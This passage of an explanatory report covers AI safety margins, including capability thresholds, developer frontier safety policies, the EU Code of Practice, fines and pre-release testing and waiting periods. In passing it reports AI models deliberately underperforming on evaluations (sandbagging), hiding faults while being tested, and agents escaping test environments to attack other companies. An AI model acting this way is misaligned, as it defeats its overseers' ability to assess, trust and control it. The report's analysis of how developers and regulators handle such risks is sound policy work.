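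In principle, the buffer only had to cover techniques that nobody had invented yet. Anthropic's definition of an ASL-3 model counted anything the model could do with known techniques that cost less than 1% of its training cost, so good tests would already have accounted for those. But techniques under that limit can still produce large gains, as the cheap ones in the review show.

The review's figures may overstate how much a model improves overall, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and each gain applies to the kind of task that the technique suits. A browser that gives a fivefold gain on research questions may give none in algebra. Anthropic later informally estimated that improvements made after training together triple effective compute each year, which is slower than the individual gains might suggest. Still, a safety margin has to cover the gain on the dangerous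 task rather than the average gain. In Anterola and colleagues' network test, a larger token budget alone kept raising the success rate.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the computation that goes into training the most advanced models grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. If g is the yearly growth and m is the margin, the margin lasts for t years, where:

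g^t = m, so t = ln(m) / ln(g)

For a fourfold margin this gives 1.386 / 2.708 = 0.51 years, or about six months. Other growth rates give these results:

| What grows each year | Total yearly growth | Fourfold margin lasts | Sixfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 5×, nothing else | 5× | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| Computation 3×, algorithms 3× | 9× | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Computation 4.2×, algorithms 2.8× | 12× | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
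| Computation 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Computation 4.2×, algorithms 2.8×, improvements after training 3× | 35× | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| Two years of 35× growth in one year | about 1,200× | 2.3 months | 3.0 months |

The 35-fold rate is Anthropic's rough estimate of the average from 2018 to 2024, and the 12-fold rate is the same estimate excluding improvements made after training. The ninefold rate is only an illustration in the footnote to its 2026 policy. The last row shows a pace that Anthropic treated in 2024 as a danger in itself, because it would suggest that AI was speeding up AI research.

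If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts six months. Anthropic adopted a six-month interval between tests in the same revision that dropped the buffer. Had it kept the buffer, a model that had just stayed below the warning level could have reached the dangerous level by the time the next tests were due. The fourfold trigger would not have prompted earlier tests, because it didn't count improvements made after training and so would have taken nearly seven months to go off. Under the old three-month interval, effective compute would have grown only 2.4-fold between tests.

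Even a hundredfold margin would last only 20 months if effective compute grew 15-fold a year. Growth is also uneven, because a company may give one model ten times the effective compute of its predecessor and use up a margin of tenfold or less in a single training run. This is why Anthropic's original policy called for tests during training.

These figures describe how soon a developer's *next* models will use up the margin. A model already on sale gets no more training computation, so only later improvements can use up its margin. If those improvements are worth a factor of three a year, a fourfold margin lasts about 15 months and a sixfold margin about 20. A single new technique worth a factor of 20 could exhaust either margin at once. The developer could then tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on one whose weights it has published.

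### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

When Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer, it promised to "act as though" a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. This margin has no fixed width because it covers every inconclusive test result, and it widens as the tests become less informative. Anthropic warned that it might apply stricter safeguards for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

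Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). The classification triggered security measures against the theft of the model's weights by criminals and other attackers outside government, as well as filters that block dangerous material, chiefly on chemical and biological weapons, in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's policy also called for a further check that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

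OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of that classification, OpenAI trained the system to refuse risky requests, kept filters running at all times, and acted against users who broke the rules. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It added automated monitoring and limited some advanced hacking functions to vetted users.

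OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 were a precaution of the same kind, but at the Critical level, so they limited the company's own internal work. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for the 25 days until tests confirmed the rating.

Other cases stay unresolved for much longer. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

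A precautionary classification is useful only if the stricter safeguards exist. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost, but higher levels may not be. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". If a developer can neither clear a model nor build the safeguards for the next level, it must stop under the rule. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before it reached that point, partly because it doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone.

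The rule also does not specify how sure a developer must be. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required, so the decision may have made little practical difference. But Anthropic's policy did not say how confident it had to be, and a developer that must be 99% sure has a much wider margin than one that must be 80% sure.

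### Jumps in ability and models that underperform

A numerical margin has to be measured on a scale, and most capability thresholds don't have one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, nine of which define capability thresholds. Most of the nine define them in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, though xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. A developer can't place an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute that produces "meaningful" help without knowing how help increases with compute. In 2024, Anthropic thought its rough predictions were safe enough because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might need better predictions later.

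Small, steady gains in a model's reliability at each step can abruptly raise its success rate on a long task. Suppose each step of a 32-step cyberattack, like the one in Anterola and colleagues' test, succeeds or fails independently. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9^32). At 98% per step, it succeeds in 52%. If the alarm is set at a 10% success rate and the danger level at 50%, this fairly modest gain in reliability moves the model past both thresholds. Testers can reduce this problem by tracking how many steps a model completes, which usually rises earlier and more gradually than the number of finished attacks.

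A model that deliberately underperforms on tests is harder to cover with a margin. If it tests like a model with a twentieth of its effective compute, a sixfold margin is too small, and nobody knows what multiple would be enough. Effective compute is probably harder to fake, since Anthropic planned to track it during early training. But staff use that figure only to decide when to test for dangerous abilities, and the model can still do badly on the tests. In 2023 Anthropic already expected that a misaligned model at ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, might be aware enough to conceal its abilities.

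Precautionary classification handles possible sandbagging somewhat better, because a developer can count it as a reason not to rule out a danger. One such reason would be OpenAI's finding that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to. But the developer has to be willing to use this argument, since it would apply to every reassuring result from a model with that ability.

### Competitor clauses

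A developer can also give up its margin in response to its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' models when judging how much risk its own would add, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed for looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it added a broader clause, under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the part from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

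By October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication, in setting their thresholds or safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may lower its security levels for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so an equally capable model from another company could keep Meta's model below the threshold. Microsoft compares its models with freely available ones, and Amazon compares its own with existing tools, which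 might include other companies' models.

The developers argue that strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere, since a criminal who can't get help from one chatbot will use another. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about the cost and competitive disadvantage of safeguards, although no framework gives this as a reason.

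The argument is fairly strong for misuse when anyone can freely download an equally capable model. It is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, because a second unsafe model reaches people the first did not. It also does little to excuse weak protection against a misaligned model, since a rival's misbehaving agents don't make a developer's own agents less likely to misbehave. Williams and colleagues note that people can combine two models to do harm that neither would allow alone. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

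These clauses also reverse what caution requires. When a developer's own model gives ambiguous test results, as Claude Opus 4 did, the developer assumes the model has crossed the threshold and adds safeguards. If it assumes the same about a rival's model with ambiguous results, it concludes that a dangerous, poorly protected model is already on the market, which gives it grounds to remove safeguards. To be cautious, it would have to require proof that the rival's model had crossed the threshold. It will rarely have that proof, because companies may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards secret.

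Small concessions can also accumulate. If five developers act in turn and each accepts 10% more risk than the one before, the fifth accepts 46% more than the first. Or a single careless release could lead several companies to accept more risk at the same time.

Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that could automate AI research if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also commits to a delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protection is weaker than theirs. It makes no such commitment if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. When the risk from the whole industry is high and a comparison with rivals plays a major part in its decision to go ahead, Anthropic must explain the comparison in its Risk Report. Its board and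 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to hide a reduction in its safety margin, but they don't limit how large the reduction can be.

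## What regulators require

A company that sets its own safety margin can also shrink or drop it, as Anthropic did with its sixfold buffer. The European Union asks companies for a margin through its AI Act, which requires *providers* (the companies that put AI models on the EU market) to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

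The margin comes from a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part and a statement from the lead drafters, who call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Providers can also comply in other ways, as the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

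The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act rather than the Code. A signatory that leaves out the safety margin therefore doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complies. A provider that never signed must still show that it has dealt with the risk, though it need not use the word "margin".

### From the margin to the release decision

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a provider first defines *systemic risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based on what a model can do, much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For other risks, the provider may choose a different test of what is acceptable.

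The provider then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of uncertainty about three things:

- **The sources of the risk.** A model may become more capable after the provider has assessed it.
- **The assessments.** Testers may under-elicit the model, or similar assessments may have been wrong before.
- **The safeguards.** People may get round them or switch them off, and a model may undermine them.

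These cover most causes of unverified risk. The exception is harm that nobody listed, because the provider applies the margin to the risks it has identified. The Code does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but a risk that this testing misses gets no margin of its own.

The Code gives no number for the margin and does not define the term. Its glossary explains "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as what providers accept as working best. If every provider keeps a vague margin, the glossary gives little basis for arguing that a vague margin is inappropriate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas the EU lets the company set both the limit and the margin.

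The Code could not easily set one percentage margin for every risk. A provider might measure hacking ability by the share of test attacks a model completes, and manipulation by how many people change their minds after talking to it. A 20% margin would mean something different on each scale. The Code could still have required providers to state their own number, but it accepts estimates of risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

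The provider must also decide whether the risks are acceptable taken together. If a model carries five separate risks, each with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster, the total chance is about one in 200 a year, which may be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable alone. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often don't explain how they would add risks up, or only imply it. Adding them up is also hard when the harms have no obvious common unit, as with cyberattack losses and damage to people's rights.

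Measure 4.2 allows a provider to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before going ahead. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall a model already on sale. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

Measure 7.2 covers the provider's Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the finding that the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. For its most capable models, it must also generally update the report every six months.

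The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, but only if it immediately sends an interim report that includes the details of the margins. The provider does not have to wait for the Office to approve the margins.

The Code also has its own competitor clause. If anyone can already download a more capable model, a provider is exempt from the Code's usual requirement to protect its model against theft. Such clauses are easiest to defend in this case, and the safety margin still applies.

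### An illustrative margin statement

Suppose a provider wants to release a model that might help criminals break into company networks. It judges the risk unacceptable if a criminal using the public version could complete a standard simulated attack in 10% of attempts. Its testers remove the safeguards and run the attack 60 times. The model fails every time, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 5%. In separate tests, the provider's filters stop 90% of attack attempts. If the tests are entirely accurate, at most about 0.5% of criminals' attempts will succeed (5% × 10%).

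The provider then allows for each uncertainty in Measure 4.1:

| Uncertainty | Reason for the allowance | Change | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Test results as they stand | – | 0.5% |
| Assessments | Outside testers once got twice the success rate that staff had found | × 2 | 1% |
| Sources of risk | Better scaffolds may double the rate before the next report, in six months | × 2 | 2% |
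| Safeguards | New jailbreaks may cut the share of attempts that the filters stop from 90% to 70% | × 3 | 6% |

The last change triples the rate because the share of attempts that get through rises from 10% to 30%. Together the allowances multiply the tested rate by 12, so with a limit of 10%, the provider may release the model only if the tested rate is 0.83% or lower. This model's tested rate is 0.5%, so it passes.

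The statement would also specify when the justification fails. With the first two allowances, the model without filters could succeed in 20% of attempts. If a new jailbreak got more than half of all attempts past the filters, the success rate would exceed 10% and the provider would have to reconsider.

A statement like this covers what Measures 4.1 and 7.2 require for the safety margin, but the AI Office could still object to it. At a 6% success rate, a criminal who makes 12 independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, so a limit of 10% per attempt looks far too high. The statement also makes no allowance for sandbagging. Because the provider has given its numbers, the Office can see where to object.

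### How well companies comply

There is little direct evidence on compliance. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" of the kind that regulators' documents require. They give no count or source, so the claim is best read as the judgment of specialists who have reviewed the field.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives more detail, though it does not grade companies against the Code. Researchers at SaferAI drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They then scored the frameworks of twelve companies on each criterion. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% that it deals with it moderately well, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may consider". Two researchers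 scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

| Area | Highest score | Median | Score for combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

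Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. The researchers treat safety margins as part of risk analysis and evaluation. Even a company that copied all its rivals' best practices would score only 39% in that area.

Some of the individual scores relate to the three uncertainties in Measure 4.1. On changes in the source of the risk, no company scored above 50% for explaining how improvements after training affect its assessments. On the assessments themselves, OpenAI scored 90% for its account of elicitation, while five companies scored zero. On safeguards, no company scored above 25% for proof that its protections against misuse are sufficient. A company that has not worked out how well its safeguards perform will struggle to say how much margin it has allowed for their failure.

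The low scores do not show that these companies are breaking the Code. SaferAI chose a demanding standard and graded what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short document would score lower than a careless one with a long document. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. They graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

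The details of a margin belong in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The Code requires a provider to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore keep a well-argued margin that the public never sees, so the AI Office is almost the only body that can check whether companies comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. It can also inspect their models and restrict access to the EU market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

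The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks under Article 55 of the Act.

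In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The AI Office was still studying the answers to its first questions.

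None of these accounts mentions safety margins. The Office may be asking about them in private, and the questions on Article 55 would be a natural place for this. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has also spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes, but it does not report any advice on the size of a margin.

The law on the test incidents is also unsettled, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Code is clearer, since Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. A signatory would therefore need a margin for the risks of its own tests.

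The AI Office may lack the staff to examine margins closely. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of tracking the latest developments in AI. A twelvefold margin is only as reliable as the three guesses behind it, and checking those guesses takes people who know how quickly scaffolds improve and how often jailbreaks succeed.

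### Disclosure in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework, which must also cover the models they use internally. The law does not require them to keep a safety margin. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

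This law can make a voluntary margin binding. A developer that promises to act at a sixth of the dangerous level and doesn't may have violated its framework. The law also discourages precise promises, because a company that breaks a numerical promise is easier to fine than one that promised only an "adequate" buffer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October 2026. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An outside auditor could check whether a company has followed its own rules, but could test the size of a margin only if the company had set one or the auditor had a standard for comparison.

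### Fines as a price

The ceiling on fines for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company that considers only the money, the threat of a fine works like a price for breaking the rules:

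expected fine = chance of a fine × size of the fine

A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion can be fined up to €1.5 billion. If breaking the rules carries a 10% chance of a fine, the expected fine is at most €150 million, or about 26 hours of turnover. It is probably lower, because regulators don't always impose the maximum.

The 10% is an assumption, since the Commission's powers over these providers are only a few months old. Its record under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is a rough guide. According to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings since April 2023 and made 20 preliminary findings of a violation. It has fined three companies between €120 million and €550 million each. Some of the remaining cases may still end in fines, but these figures leave out companies that never faced a proceeding.

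The chance of a fine also depends on whether the Commission finds out about a violation. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press. A missing margin should be easier to spot than a hidden incident, because the Model Report must describe the margin. Poor tests behind a reported margin would be much harder to detect.

Suppose that keeping a proper margin would delay a model and cost the company €400 million in profit. If the company considered only the fine, it would skip the margin and save €250 million on average. The fine would deter it only if the chance of paying the full €1.5 billion were above about 27%. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would have almost no effect on such a company, which takes in that much roughly every ten minutes.

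The power to restrict access to the market may be a stronger deterrent. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €10 billion in sales. Even at a 2% chance of exclusion, the expected loss is €200 million, more than the expected fine. The threat is less believable for a popular model, because the Commission would also be taking it away from the many European businesses that use it.

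Neither penalty is based on the cost of the harm. The ceiling on the fine depends on the company's turnover, so it is the same whether the missing margin causes no harm or a catastrophe. If a release caused €200 billion in damage, the maximum fine of €1.5 billion would be less than 1% of the loss. A company that followed the rules and caused the same damage might owe no fine, and its victims would have to rely on civil liability.

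## Testing periods, waiting periods and delays

A safety margin is often based on guesses, such as how many new jailbreaks will get past a filter in the next six months. A developer that delays release can replace some of those guesses with evidence. Its testers find more faults, its engineers finish safeguards they would otherwise have added after release, and outside reviewers can report in time to affect the decision.

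Some delays end when a piece of work is done, and others have a set length. A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a model for specified purposes.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a model has a serious fault that testers need six weeks on average to find. As long as it stays hidden, they are equally likely to find it on any given day. The chance that it is still hidden after t days is then:

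P(hidden) = e^(−t/42)

Here e is about 2.718, and 42 is the number of days in six weeks. The table gives the results under "All faults alike" and two variations. In "Half easy, half hard", half the faults take one week on average to find and the other half take 11, so the overall average is still six. In "A fifth never found", one fault in five never appears in tests, and the rest take six weeks on average to find.

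| Time spent testing | All faults alike | Half easy, half hard | A fifth never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 85% | 64% | 88% |
| 14 days | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| 28 days | 51% | 36% | 61% |
| 42 days | 37% | 29% | 49% |
| 60 days | 24% | 23% | 39% |
| 90 days | 12% | 16% | 29% |

If all faults are alike, testing for 60 days instead of 14 cuts the chance that a given fault is still hidden from 72% to 24%. Another 30 days lowers it by only 12 percentage points. Even 90 days may not be enough for a model with many faults. If it has ten, testers have only a 29% chance of finding them all in that time.

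Some real faults are probably easy to find and others hard, which makes early results misleading. In the case where half are easy, testers find just over half of all the faults in the first fortnight, and most of those left are hard. A developer that extrapolated from that fortnight would expect about 1% of the faults to remain after 90 days, but 16% would remain.

Some faults can't appear until a model has run for a long time or alongside many copies of itself. The LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists swarms of agents, long tasks and memory as areas where short tests are likely to miss problems. If an agent starts to misbehave only after it has built up a month of memories, a 14-day test can't catch it unless testers supply the memories artificially. A model that recognises tests may hide a fault for as long as testing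 lasts.

The average of six weeks is also an assumption, and it depends on how many people are looking and how good their methods are. Two testers may well find fewer faults in 90 days than 50 testers find in 14. If a fault turns up on day 85 of a 90-day period, the developer has only five days to fix it, unless it is willing to extend the delay.

### How long developers test

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, the team tested the model for nearly a week and concluded that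 it was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

The team had a specific question to answer, which helps explain why the week was so much shorter than the periods in the table. Testers can usually check whether a model gives good advice on biological weapons much faster than they can search for faults nobody has thought of. The extra week therefore provides little evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

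The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a reasonable answer for existing tests, which a computer can run overnight, but it is less convincing for discoveries like those that took two months with GPT-4.

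The EU's Code of Practice gives a number for testing time but not for its safety margin. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires providers to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Because this isn't a minimum, a provider that allows five days doesn't automatically break the Code, but it would need a good explanation. After 20 business days, about half the faults in the simplest version of the model would still be hidden.

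Another appendix requires that independent outside evaluators also get adequate time. A provider may skip an outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also proceed without one if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. In that case, it must count the lack of an outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

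### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face how badly agents could misbehave. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to use the extra time to run their operations better, align models with human intentions, study how models work internally, and test them.

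On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken by itself. Three of those steps are easy to confuse because they all involve a delay:

| What Anthropic is holding back | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | In January at the earliest, after at least six weeks, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
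| General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers have improved enough |
| Use of a new frontier model for research on later models | 14 days after the wait begins |

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports that it is also setting up new computing systems that should make its models' weights harder to steal. The number of issues fixed doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain.

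Anthropic paused general release for a different reason. It found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model, but Amodei did not tie the pause in general release to the six weeks. The start of pre-training in January would not by itself allow Anthropic to resume general releases.

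Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. That restriction resembles OpenAI's limits on Astra in August and is separate from the 14-day rule, which applies to research on future models and exempts safety work.

Only some of these delays are reserves against unverified risk. Anthropic knew its classifiers were inadequate, so the release pause gives it time to repair a known fault. It began the pre-training delay without having found such a fault, and it adopted the 14-day rule for models it has not yet built. Those two are closer to true reserves because they allow for problems nobody has found yet.

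Amodei described the delays to internal use and release as "costly". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he published the essay, less than two weeks after the company was listed on the stock market, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the cost of waiting, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that announces a delay.

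### A waiting period set by law

Amodei wants the US Congress to require a longer version of the 14-day rule for every leading developer. The wait is meant to address *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more capable successors. He thinks current models can't do this without people but may be able to in the near future. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the plan. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

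Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to slowing development by limiting the computing power companies spend on AI research, but prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company could then train its next model sooner by finishing its safeguards sooner, whereas a cap on computing power would apply equally to careful and careless companies.

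Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends. In the simplest version of the hidden-fault model, that leaves a 72% chance that a fault is still hidden, compared with 24% after 60 days. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The gap is understandable for a company acting alone, because it bears the whole burden of the delay while its competitors carry on. It also shows that a voluntary reserve may be much shorter than its own advocate thinks the risk requires.

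### How much a wait slows AI research

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much the proposed waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. They used the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which simulates how quickly AI would improve as it takes over more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

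The effect is small because researchers don't stop work during the wait. They use the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly behind. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If the wait lasts w days and the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, each wait costs:

days lost = w × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. If the new model would double the speed, they lose 30 days. With four such models in a row, they would lose 120 days, which is close to Gould and Bostock's result, although their simulation is more complicated.

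The estimate also depends on assumptions about how AI research works. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes the assumptions in a recent version of the AI Futures model, which may not be exactly the version Gould and Bostock used. In that version, computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress, and the AI's "research taste", or judgment about experiments, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The project's median forecast for an AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027.

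ronbodkin built a variation that separates two kinds of judgment. One is about whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which an AI can learn fairly easily because the answer comes back as a measurement. The other is about whether a better measurement means a better model in real use, which is harder to learn. If the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the variation puts the expert-beating AI in February 2029. If it improves as fast as the first, the date is June 2027. One uncertain assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, nearly five times as much as the 60-day wait moves it in Gould and Bostock's simulation.

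A slower takeoff would not necessarily make the waiting period less effective. Each new model would speed up research by less, so each wait would cause less delay, but developers might go through more models, and so more waits, before reaching superintelligence. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the timing and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The 126-day figure is best read as a few months, if the model behind it is about right.

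Amodei had hoped that pacing might give "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not, which is a serious objection if the waiting period is meant to be the main way to slow development. The same result makes the wait look better as a testing period, because a developer could study each new model for 60 days and reach the end of the whole process only about four months later than it otherwise would. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stronger rule, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. That rule would slow development more because the permitted models would be further behind.

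### Checking a delay from outside

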